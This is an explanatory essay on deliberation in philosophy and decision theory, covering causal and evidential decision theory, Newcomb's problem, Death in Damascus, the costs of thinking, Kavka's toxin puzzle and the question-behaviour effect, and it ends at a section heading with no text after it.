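# Deliberation as action: what thinking about a choice does before the choice is final

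## What happens between facing a choice and making it?

Deliberation is thinking about what to do. It begins when an agent faces a choice between options, which are acts the agent believes are open to it, and lasts until the choice is final. Philosophers of action study how deliberation leads to decisions and how decisions lead to acts. Decision theorists study which option a rational agent should take, given what the agent believes and wants, and they usually treat deliberation as a calculation that doesn't change its inputs. That assumption fails in some choices, because deliberation takes time, other people may predict or watch it, and it gives the agent information about what the agent is going to do.

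### Leaning, deciding and doing

Suppose a woman is offered a job in another city. She weighs the salary against the friends she would leave, and by the end of the evening she leans towards going. This leaning is an inclination, which can grow or reverse while she thinks and doesn't settle the matter. If she makes up her mind on Tuesday to go, she has made a decision. The decision leaves her with an intention, a state that may last for weeks before she acts on it. Performance is the act itself, in this case signing the contract.

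Holton (2009), in *Free Will V*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, distinguishes deciding *that* an option is best, which ends in a belief, from deciding *to* take it, which ends in an intention. People can do either without the other. A smoker may conclude that quitting is best and carry on smoking, and someone with no time to rank the options may simply choose one. Holton thinks the judgement that an option is best often comes after the choice or develops alongside it. An option appeals, the agent imagines taking it, the imagining changes the agent's judgement, and the new judgement strengthens or weakens the original appeal. The moment of choice may then be vague. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Shepherd (2014) quotes in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, instead holds that to decide is to actively form an intention in a single moment, and that the deliberation beforehand is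 separate.

People can still reverse a choice after making up their minds. On Michael Bratman's influential account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), people tend to keep an intention without reconsidering it, which lets them plan. But the commitment can be overridden, so the woman with the job offer can still change her mind on Wednesday. A decision may also fail to produce the act. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Causal Decision Theory*, a driver decides to cross a flooded stretch of road. Crossing would save time, but the water may be deep enough to swamp the car before it reaches the other side, so deciding to cross can be a bad idea even when getting across would be good.

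Experimenters have looked for the point after which a person can no longer cancel a simple bodily movement. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a study in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues gave people stop signals as they prepared to move. The participants could cancel the movement if the signal came earlier than about 200 milliseconds before it began, even though the brain activity that precedes voluntary movement had already started. Matsuhashi and Hallett put the limit at about 130 milliseconds, according to *Probing for Intentions*. Even when it is too late to keep a movement from starting, its target may still change. The experiments in *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset* (2021) support the view that people go on deliberating while they move and sometimes switch to the other target.

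*Non-Decision Time* (2024), a paper on the timing of decisions, defines the end of a decision as the point when the response is inevitable and new information can no longer alter it. If we extend this to choices in general, a choice is final once nothing the agent could still think or learn would change which option it takes. For a button press, that point comes a fraction of a second before the finger moves. For a job offer, it comes when the agent signs the contract, or later if the contract has a cooling-off period.

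### Credence and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by its options, the possible states of the world, and the outcome of each option in each state. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so an agent's credences in a complete set of rival states add up to 1. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. It need not measure money or selfish advantage. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

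Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of someone who finds a mushroom and has credence 0.8 that it is a tasty paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility 1, death −100, and going hungry −1. Eating therefore has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, against −1 for leaving the mushroom alone. The rational agent leaves it, although the likeliest result of eating it is a pleasant one. (Nobody expects to end up with −19.2 of anything. "Expected" here just means "weighted by probability".)

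The method goes wrong if the states depend on the options. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail, and conclude that he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. One remedy is to define the states using only facts the agent cannot affect, including facts about what would follow from each option, such as whether the student *would* pass if he studied.

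### Two ways to weigh the states

Write K for a state that the agent cannot affect, P for the agent's credences and u(A, K) for the utility of taking option A when K holds. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

where Σ means "add up over all the states K". Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses the same formula and takes each K to be a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, ranks options by

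V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

where P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that it takes option A. The formulas differ only in these weights. A causal decision theorist looks for the option with the best expected effects, and an evidential decision theorist looks for the option that would be the best news.

Both methods give the same answer in the mushroom case, because eating a mushroom is no evidence about its species. They can give different answers when an act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to cause. Such evidence is common. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

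### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of conflict in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this and believes that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever option the agent takes.

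| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out the evidential values for a predictor of this accuracy:

- V(opaque box only) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000
- V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

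EDT thus ranks taking one box far ahead. For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the million is there, whatever that credence may be:

- U(opaque box only) = 1,000,000 × p
- U(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one at every value of p. One-boxers point out that people who take one box mostly leave with $1 million, while those who take both mostly leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that the money is already in place, so anyone who takes one box gives up a guaranteed $1,000, and that the predictor has merely set up a situation that rewards irrationality. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent should care about what its act indicates or only about what it causes.

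### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the second case in 1978, adapting an old tale. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) reprints their version. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that the appointment was always for Aleppo. Now suppose the man knows that Death predicts weeks ahead where each person will be and writes that city in an appointment book. He also knows that he will die if he is in the city in the book and survive if he is in the other one.

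The payoffs below come from *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023). Survival is worth 10, death 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1. We assume that Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, wherever the man goes.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

The evidential calculation is short:

- V(stay) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1
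- V(flee) = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0

Either act is bad news about where Death will be, so by EDT the man may as well save himself the journey. For CDT, let d be his credence that Death goes to Damascus:

- U(stay) = 10 × (1 − d) = 10 − 10d
- U(flee) = 9d − (1 − d) = 10d − 1

Fleeing is better than staying if d is above 0.55, worse if d is below it, and equally good at 0.55. The causal decision theorist did not need to know p in Newcomb's problem, but here the better choice depends on d, which the story does not specify.

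### How thinking changes the numbers

What the man believes about Death depends on what he believes about himself. Let q be his credence that he will flee. (A credence about an option that one is still deliberating about is an act credence.) If Death is right 90% of the time, then

d = 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.9 − 0.8q

and every change in q changes the expected utilities by CDT:

| Credence that he will flee (q) | Credence that Death goes to Damascus (d) | U(stay) | U(flee) |
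|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |

Suppose he starts out fairly sure that he will stay. Death is then probably coming to Damascus, so fleeing looks much better. Seeing this, he becomes more confident that he will flee, which makes it likelier that Aleppo is in the book, and now staying looks better. All his new information comes from noticing where his own thinking is heading. Decision theorists call this decision instability, where leaning towards an option makes another option look better. Neither option here is ratifiable, meaning that neither would still have the highest expected utility supposing he had finally decided on it. The two options tie at q = 0.4375, where each is worth 4.5.

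Newcomb's problem has the same dependence without the instability. As an agent's credence that it will take only the opaque box rises from 0 to 1, its credence that the million is in that box rises from 0.1 to 0.9. According to CDT, the value of taking both boxes then rises from 101,000 to 901,000, while the value of taking only the opaque box rises from 100,000 to 900,000. Taking both boxes therefore stays ahead by 1,000 throughout.

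This doesn't affect EDT as long as the conditional credences P(K | A) stay fixed, because V(A) then doesn't depend on the act credences. Whether the conditional credences stay fixed is disputed. Huttegger explains that some evidentialists think an agent who comes to know its own beliefs and desires learns most of what it could have learned from its act, so the gap between the conditional credences shrinks during deliberation.

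### Choice as a calculation and choice as a process

In the usual picture, a choice is static. The agent starts with its credences and utilities, calculates the expected utility of each option once, and takes the option with the highest. The agent may think while setting up the problem, but the theory applies only after that. Huttegger notes that acts do not even have probabilities in the standard framework of economics. This does no harm in the mushroom case, because thinking about whether one will eat the mushroom has no bearing on whether it is poisonous.

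The dynamic picture, which Brian Skyrms did most to develop, treats deliberation as a loop. An agent's credences about what it will do bear on its credences about states, which determine expected utilities. Considering those expected utilities gives the agent reason to revise its credences about what it will do, and the loop repeats. Armendt argues for taking this loop seriously on the grounds that a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when choosing. A man who has just noticed that he is about to flee has a relevant belief that he lacked a minute ago, so an expected utility he calculated before noticing is out of date.

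*Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog, describes a case where the difference has practical consequences. The man may pay a small fee to let a coin toss choose his city, and Death cannot predict the coin. Suppose there is no travel cost and he is completely undecided. He gives himself an even chance of surviving in either city, and the coin offers the same chance for a fee, so on a single calculation he should not pay. But once he leans towards Damascus, his estimated chance of surviving there falls below one half, and he has to compare it with the coin again.

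The dynamic picture has problems of its own. Real agents have limited time, and Huttegger accepts that endless updating is an idealisation, better suited to comparing the best versions of rival theories than to guiding people. The dynamic picture also assumes that agents have credences about what they will do while they are still deliberating. Isaac Levi denied this, holding that deliberation crowds out prediction, while Joyce defends such credences.

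Another question is what effects thinking has. The loop works by changing the agent's credences, but Shepherd describes how deliberation can change desires too. Picturing an option vividly can reveal features the agent had overlooked and so change what it prefers. Deliberation also takes time, and someone who can observe it may respond before it ends. The remaining question is whether the agent can reach a stable choice. However long the man in Damascus thinks, settling on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other, and it is far from obvious what would make his final choice rational.

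## Is deliberating itself an act with effects?

The man in Damascus changes his situation just by thinking, because his thoughts are evidence about where Death will be. Deliberation also has effects that don't depend on any predictor. It takes time, it can produce an intention long before the agent has to act, and it can be miserable. If deliberating is something an agent does, the agent can weigh these effects like those of any other act. If it merely happens to the agent, as a sneeze does, the agent can at best arrange for more or less of it.

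### Do people do their own thinking?

In *Mental Action*, Peacocke describes mental actions as things people do intentionally with their minds, such as adding 67 and 78 or deciding to go to the park. By contrast, when the visual system combines colour and shape into one object, something in the mind is active but the person isn't doing anything. Philosophers used to argue about whether mental actions exist. According to Peacocke, most now accept that they do and argue about how much of mental life consists of them.

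Galen Strawson thinks very little of deliberation is action. In a 2003 paper he described most thinking as "mental ballistics". Someone who wants to imagine a pink elephant settles on the description and then waits for the image, just as a darts player can only watch the dart after throwing it. On his view, practical deliberation works the same way. People may set their minds to a problem and bring their attention back when it wanders, and these can be real acts. But the considerations come to mind by themselves, and the decision they lead to is a kind of rational reflex.

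Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, finds two arguments for mental passivity, one from how thinking feels and one from control. Against the first, Seli points out that beliefs about agency can affect the feeling of agency. People usually perceive the time between a voluntary movement and its effect as shorter than it is. Lynn and colleagues (2014) found that this shortening was weaker in participants who had just read essays against free will. Strawson may therefore feel passive because of his theory, in which case the feeling can't support the theory. But Seli presents this explanation only as a possibility, and the experiment involved bodily movements rather than thinking.

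The argument from control matters more. Strawson denies that people control the results of their thinking, because they get those results only by doing something else, such as concentrating. Seli replies that people lack direct control even over the few mental acts that Strawson accepts. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu extends the objection to the body. A woman who reaches for a glass doesn't choose the path of her hand, the force of her grip or the order in which her muscles contract. If automatic parts kept a process from being an act, reaching for a glass wouldn't be one either. Wu's better example is a pianist who practises a left-hand passage until it is automatic, so as to play the whole piece as intended.

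This seems right, and it leaves Strawson's description largely intact. Thoughts may well arrive unbidden while the person who is having them deliberates on purpose. (Philosophers have the same dispute about belief. Li (2026), in *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness*, lists a "ballistic" theory on which agency belongs only to the acts that lead up to a belief.)

### How can a decision be intentional?

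Deciding is a harder case than deliberating because, on Mele's view, it is a momentary act. Mele (2003), in *Deciding*, distinguishes it from passively acquiring an intention. For example, someone who walks into a dark room and reaches for the switch intends to turn on the light but probably never decided to.

Shepherd raises a problem for this view. When the basketball player Magic Johnson takes a hook shot, his intention to take that shot guides his movements. Before deciding, an agent usually has no such guide, because its intention to decide *what to do* doesn't favour any option. If the agent already intended to decide on the hook shot, there would be little left to decide. So it is unclear how the agent controls which decision it makes, and one might conclude with Strawson that decisions just happen. A desire to do whatever is best doesn't help, since it doesn't specify which option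 is best.

Shepherd's solution treats deliberation as a skill. He borrows an example from Randolph Clarke, in which Sue is dancing freely to the Grateful Dead and swivels her hips. She didn't plan the swivel, but it is intentional because her intention to dance, together with what she hears and sees, brings out a movement she has mastered. A practised deliberator has likewise mastered mental operations such as imagining, comparing, supposing and forming an intention. While attending to an option, the deliberator recognises a sign that it is time to settle on it. The intention to decide what to do then produces a new intention, which takes its content from that option.

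On Shepherd's account, an agent who comes to intend something with no deliberation at all hasn't performed an intentional act of deciding. He accepts this drawback but softens it by allowing deliberation to be extremely short. For example, a shopper facing two identical cartons may only need to notice that it doesn't matter which one she takes. In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He argues that people ordinarily make decisions intentionally without having intended to make those particular decisions, and that some other kinds of action are like this too.

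ScienceAlert (2026) describes an argument by the neuroscientist Tom James that the brain has no separate deciding stage between perceiving and acting. James compares decisions to a university's "deciding" to close early, which is shorthand for many meetings and calls. He ran no experiments for the paper, and he accepts that people make decisions. If he is right, it may be a mistake to look for one brain event that is the decision, but it wouldn't follow that the person did nothing, since the university in his example still closed early.

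Decision theory can therefore treat decisions as options. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) argues that an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make, rather than the outward acts it hopes will follow. The driver at the flooded road can be sure of being able to decide to cross, but not of crossing.

### Why deliberation cannot come first

If deliberating is an act, one popular idea about acting for reasons runs into trouble. The idea is that what makes an act reasonable, as opposed to a mere twitch, is that the agent deliberated beforehand. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that this can't be true in general:

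1. Suppose that an agent acts for a reason only if it has first deliberated about the act.
2. Deliberating is itself a voluntary act, and agents do it for reasons.
3. So the agent must first have deliberated about whether to deliberate.
4. That earlier deliberation was an act done for reasons too, so it needed another before it, and so on without end.

If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, and deliberating is itself an act done for reasons, nobody could ever get started. A defender of this requirement might ask only that the agent be *able* to deliberate about the act, but Arpaly and Schroeder hold that this also leads to regresses and related difficulties. They conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. A driver who brakes for a child has an excellent reason to brake but thinks about it only afterwards,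 if at all. On this view, deliberation is a useful tool for hard cases, and people use it by relying on the same unreflective abilities it is supposed to improve.

One could reject the second step by agreeing with Strawson that deliberation is not an act. That also stops the regress, but it means that the start of deliberation happens to the agent, which is close to what Arpaly and Schroeder wanted to show. Shepherd's account is compatible with theirs. The intention to decide what to do needn't come from an earlier decision, because an agent can acquire intentions passively, for instance when it notices two roads where it expected one.

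### What a minute's thought is worth

Deliberating takes time that an agent could use for something else. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with "type I" rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or other resources. "Type II" rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, show why the difference matters with the example of a chess program that always finds the best move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time before making its first move.

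The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a rule for when to stop. They assign a value to each further piece of thinking, which they call a computation. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets it out, this value is the expected improvement in the decision, if the agent does the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the thinking involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the option that currently looks best. For a single step of thought after which the agent must choose, the rule becomes:

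value of thinking = (expected utility of the option that will look best afterwards) − (expected utility of the option that looks best now) − (cost of thinking)

Suppose one option now looks worth 10 and another looks worth 9, and a minute's thought has a 20% chance of showing that the second is really worth 14. If 9 is the probability-weighted average of the estimates that thinking could produce, the second option's estimate must fall to 7.75 in the other 80% of cases, since 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 7.75 = 9.

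| What the minute's thought shows | Chance | First option | Second option | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second option better than it looked | 0.2 | 10 | 14 | Second, worth 14 |
| Second option worse than it looked | 0.8 | 10 | 7.75 | First, worth 10 |

An agent who thinks for a minute can expect 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8, compared with 10 for choosing at once. Thinking gains 0.8 on average, so it is worthwhile if the thinking itself loses the agent 0.5, but not if it loses 1. The choice stays the same 80% of the time, and the agent then takes the first option a minute later.

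The gain from deliberating comes entirely from the chance that the agent will change its mind. If, at best, the agent could learn that the second option is worth 9.9, still less than the first, it would take the first option whatever it learned. A minute of deliberation would then be wasted, even if it had very little downside. People can therefore sensibly stop thinking about a choice while still very unsure how good the options are.

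The phrase "continues in the best way" also matters. Suppose the same discovery takes two minutes of thought, the agent loses 0.3 for each minute, and it learns nothing from the first minute alone. An agent that looks only one minute ahead expects to lose 0.3 and gain nothing, so it stops, while an agent that considers both minutes together expects to gain 0.8 and lose 0.6, so it continues.

People seem to think more when they have more to gain. Bulley and Schacter, in *What is deliberation, and how does it influence our decisions?*, cite work by Ian Ballard and colleagues suggesting that the brain works harder on trade-offs between present and future when more money is at stake. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, gives the everyday example of David, a grocery shopper who takes more trouble over a product the more likely it is to be bad. He takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is dented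 or leaking, but he checks the date on the milk, because his shop sometimes leaves old bottles on the shelf, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Engineers also weigh the benefits of deliberation against its drawbacks. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) does this for software agents that operate graphical interfaces, where reasoning, gathering evidence and checking results all add to the delay.

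All this assumes that thinking changes the agent's estimates and uses resources but otherwise leaves the options unchanged. If another person can predict or watch the deliberation, the options may get better or worse while the agent thinks.

### Deciding how long to decide

To follow Russell and Wefald's rule, an agent has to estimate what a minute's thought would be worth, and making the estimate takes time. Whether to spend ten seconds or thirty on it is another decision, which may also call for thought. In daily life everyone stops at some point, as Lin notes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, which asks what would make it rational to stop there.

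The difficulty is practical as well as philosophical. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), an agent can make its thinking optimal at one level only by doing a great deal of computation one level up. An agent that already solves problems well will often do worse by managing its thinking perfectly than by not managing it at all, because it finds the same solution either way and the management takes extra computation. Russell and Subramanian add that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

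One response is that the regress rests on a misreading of decision theory. In *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz considers someone out for a walk, who could at any moment start humming the national anthem or work out 181 + 457. Nobody could keep calculating the expected utility of every such act. But the principle of maximising expected utility only specifies which acts an agent should choose, and doesn't require the agent to find them by calculating. A walker who keeps walking without considering the alternatives may be doing what the principle recommends.

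That removes the obligation to calculate, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether to keep thinking. Herbert Simon's answer was satisficing, which means setting a standard in advance and stopping at the first option that meets it. Weatherson uses the word more broadly, for any method of choosing that takes account of the time and effort it requires, and argues that rational people satisfice in this sense. Frankie Lee, a character he takes from a Bob Dylan song, has to pick one ten-dollar note from several, any of which might be counterfeit. Weatherson thinks that in many cases like this the rational thing is to ignore the risk, even if this sometimes means missing the option with the highest expected utility. One can still ask how Frankie Lee knows that this is such a case.

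Lin's own solution lets the agent stop once further thought about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts, even if the agent hasn't shown that stopping is best. This standard is lower than Good's, and people could plausibly meet it. But the agent must be able to see what is obvious without further investigation, so here too something other than deliberation has to end the regress.

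Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, instead accepts the regress. He adds every way of thinking further to the list of options, then every way of choosing among those, and so on past all the finite levels. The resulting model describes how the agent perceives everything it could do, including every way of improving its perceptions. Once the list is complete, the agent must pick the option it perceives as best. Lipman thereby achieves his aim of showing that economists can model limited rationality as optimal choice without contradicting themselves, but his model offers little help to a person deciding whether to think longer about a job offer.

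Russell and Subramanian shift optimisation to the agent's program, and call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is the best it could run given its hardware and the situations it will meet. The program may contain crude rules for when to stop thinking. These rules will sometimes give bad results, but the agent never has to justify them case by case, because the designer has already compared them with the alternatives. Russell and Subramanian liken this to the move in ethics from judging single acts to judging general rules. They also cite Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department admits PhD students, where the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

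This works well for a designer with time to spare. People got their stopping rules mostly from evolution, upbringing and habit, with no guarantee that these rules are the best available. Still, bounded optimality and Arpaly and Schroeder's argument both support the view that an agent can be rational in when it starts and stops deliberating without having deliberated about it.

### An intention that pays

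Deliberation can also matter through the intentions it produces. An intention is usually useful because it leads to the act, but some intentions have effects even if the agent never acts on them. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, who wrote about nuclear deterrence, called these "autonomous effects". For example, a government that sincerely intends to retaliate may prevent an attack and so never have to retaliate.

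Kavka isolated the problem in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. If a reliable brain scanner confirms your intention, the money will be in your bank account tomorrow morning, and you may keep it whether or not you then drink the toxin. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis or betting a fortune that you will drink.

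The money is harder to get than it looks, even though you need only form an intention and can then change your mind. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and that drinking won't affect it. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If you are rational and expect to remain so, you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them, since intentions depend on reasons for the act itself.

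The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He thought that an agent should compare whole courses of action, and there are three on paper:

- intend to drink, and drink: $1 million and a day's illness
- intend to drink, then don't: $1 million and no illness
- never intend to drink: no money and no illness

Forming the intention and then not drinking the toxin would be best, but this option isn't really available, because someone who foresees backing out can't form the intention. Forming the intention and drinking is still far better than not forming it. Gauthier therefore held that it is rational to form the intention and also to drink the toxin the next day, because the agent is then carrying out a plan that leaves it better off than if it had never adopted it. On this view, the effects of forming the intention are reasons both to form it and to act on it.

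Michael Bratman, whose account of intentions stresses that they resist reconsideration, rejects the second half of this. By the afternoon, the agent can affect only what happens from then on, and the million has already been won or lost. Bratman does think that sticking to a plan can be rational when it goes against the agent's present preferences, as when someone who has resolved to have one glass of wine wants a second. The drinker who sticks to the resolution will be glad of it the next morning, but a person who drinks the toxin would look back on it as a day's illness for nothing. Since the agent can foresee this at midnight, the agent can't rationally form the intention to drink.

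Other critics say the million is a reason to *want* the intention, or to bring it about indirectly if Kavka hadn't forbidden that, but not a reason on which you can directly form it. Similarly, a bribe to believe that the moon is made of cheese gives you nothing to base the belief on. This seems the most natural diagnosis, though Gauthier's supporters can fairly object that it leaves rational people poorer than they might have been.

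The puzzle also bears on Mele's view that deciding is an act. If it is, we need to explain why you can raise your arm for a million dollars but can't decide to drink for a million dollars. Shepherd's account suggests an explanation. An agent forms an intention on recognising that the option is one to settle on, and the billionaire's offer doesn't make drinking look any better. Deciding may then be an act that people can perform only when they see something in favour of what they are deciding to do.

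### Waiting with the choice open

Undecided people also have feelings about what is coming. Bulley and Schacter describe the economist George Loewenstein's observation that many people would like to put off going to the dentist, but book the earliest slot once they realise that waiting would mean weeks of dread. If each day of dread lowers utility by 1 unit and the inconvenience of an early appointment lowers it by 5, the early appointment is better whenever it saves more than five days of waiting.

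Dread can outlast a decision, so it isn't quite the same as a burden of deliberation. A person who has firmly booked the dentist for next month will go on dreading the appointment. Deciding ends the dread sooner if it brings the event forward, or if the worst part was not knowing what one would do. Weatherson counts unpleasantness, alongside computation and investigation, among the burdens of difficult ways of choosing. A type II rational agent should take that unpleasantness into account when deciding whether to deliberate for another day.

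Anticipation can also be pleasant. In a 1987 study, Loewenstein asked students how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice after various delays. They would pay more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one, apparently because they would enjoy looking forward to it. And more thought doesn't always make people more patient. Bulley and Schacter cite research by Ran Kivetz and colleagues on consumers who expect to regret missing out on pleasures and so deliberately splurge on an expensive dinner or a better car. An observer might call these purchases impulsive, although they took a lot of thought.

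### Asking people what they will do

If thinking about a choice can change its outcome, asking people to predict their own behaviour ought to change what they do. The psychologist Steven Sherman tested this in experiments published in 1980. In the best-known one, callers asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society if asked. Nearly half predicted that they would. Some days later, a different caller made the actual request, and about 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with about 4% of people who had not been asked for one.

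The predictions were far too generous about what people would have done if they hadn't been asked to predict. But making a prediction moved people's behaviour towards it, so the error shrank from about 44 percentage points to about 17. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. Predicting could also make people less compliant. His participants underestimated how readily people would write an essay against their own views or sing the national anthem over the telephone, and those who had made a prediction later refused more often than those who hadn't.

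Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect, but they disagree about why it occurs. A question may bring existing attitudes to mind, lead people to imagine the act, or make them uncomfortable about falling short of what they said. Sherman's comparison can't separate these explanations, since the control group heard no question. It also can't show how much a prediction would add for someone who is already deliberating and so already has the options in mind.

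In 1987, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported that about 87% of the students they asked whether they expected to vote did vote, compared with about 62% of those they didn't ask. But the groups were small, and later results have been much less dramatic. When Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated the experiment with a far larger sample in 2003, they found no increase in turnout.

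Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a better idea of the effect's usual size. They measure it in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) | Randomised trials on health-related behaviour | 0.09 |
| Wilding and colleagues (2016) | Studies of many kinds of behaviour | 0.14 |
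| Wood and colleagues (2016) | 116 published tests | 0.24 |

Sherman's charity result would be about 1.3 on the same scale. Even the averages in the table may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Rodrigues and colleagues found signs of this bias, and Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies. If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.09 would raise the share to about 54%, and one of 0.24 to about 61%.

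## What changes when others can predict or read the deliberation?

Asking people what they will do may change their behaviour because they hear the question while they can still act on it. A prediction can also matter to someone who isn't told about it. In Newcomb's problem, a million dollars depends on a prediction that the agent learns only by opening the box. The agent's thinking can influence the prediction only if the thinking comes first.

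### Before and after the prediction

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) sets out the order of events that Newcomb's problem needs. The predictor examines the participant, makes a prediction and fills the boxes. The participant then enters another room, with paper, pencil and plenty of time to think.

The order of deliberation and prediction matters because thoughts that come before the prediction could influence it. Suppose a woman hears about Newcomb's problem a week before the predictor examines her, and the predictor is good at detecting which choice people are inclined to make. If she could become a committed one-boxer by then, she would help cause the predictor to put in the million. Causal decision theory would favour doing so, and for that week it would agree with evidential decision theory. Once the boxes are full, nothing she thinks can affect their contents,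 and the two theories disagree again.

How early she would have to start depends on the predictor's method. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who goes by the agent's DNA at birth. No resolution the agent makes during its life could influence that prediction. At the other extreme, Peter Slezak has suggested a predictor who reads the brain 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person becomes aware of deciding. Neal dismisses this because half a second leaves no time to deliberate.

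### Could you be the simulation?

A predictor can create a conflict between the two theories without reading anyone's thoughts. With the usual sums of money, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time about both those who take one box and those who take two. Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could reach this accuracy today by recording how often people of different ages, educations and backgrounds take one box. The participant's thoughts in the second room can't change her background or the statistics, and Neal concludes that she should take both boxes.

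An accuracy of 99.99% would be much harder to reach. A person's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation, which can't be predicted from statistics about similar people. Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, though perhaps not one good enough for the prediction.

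Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and its experience would be just like the participant's. Someone looking at the two boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, and her choice would have different effects in the two cases:

- If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.
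- If she is the real participant, taking one box loses her $1,000.

If her credence that she is the simulation is one half, the advantage of taking one box is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500. These are all causal effects, so by CDT she should take one box. For any credence s that she is the simulation, taking one box is better when 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or s > 1/1001.

The argument works only if she cares about what the real participant gets, since a simulation can't spend money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care, because her thoughts are almost identical to the real participant's and she may be that person. One could also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since she can't be sure that the prediction came before her choice. Neal accepts that reading, but thinks it makes a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor impossible.

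Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. The real participant and all three simulations take one box with probability p, each choosing independently. The chance that at least two simulations take one box is q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real participant can expect 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it averages eight cents more than always taking one box. Taking both boxes very occasionally rarely changes the majority, and it sometimes collects the extra $1,000. Neal takes this as proof that the participant shouldn't treat herself and the simulations as one person who must always make the same choice.

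### Does this always recover the best policy?

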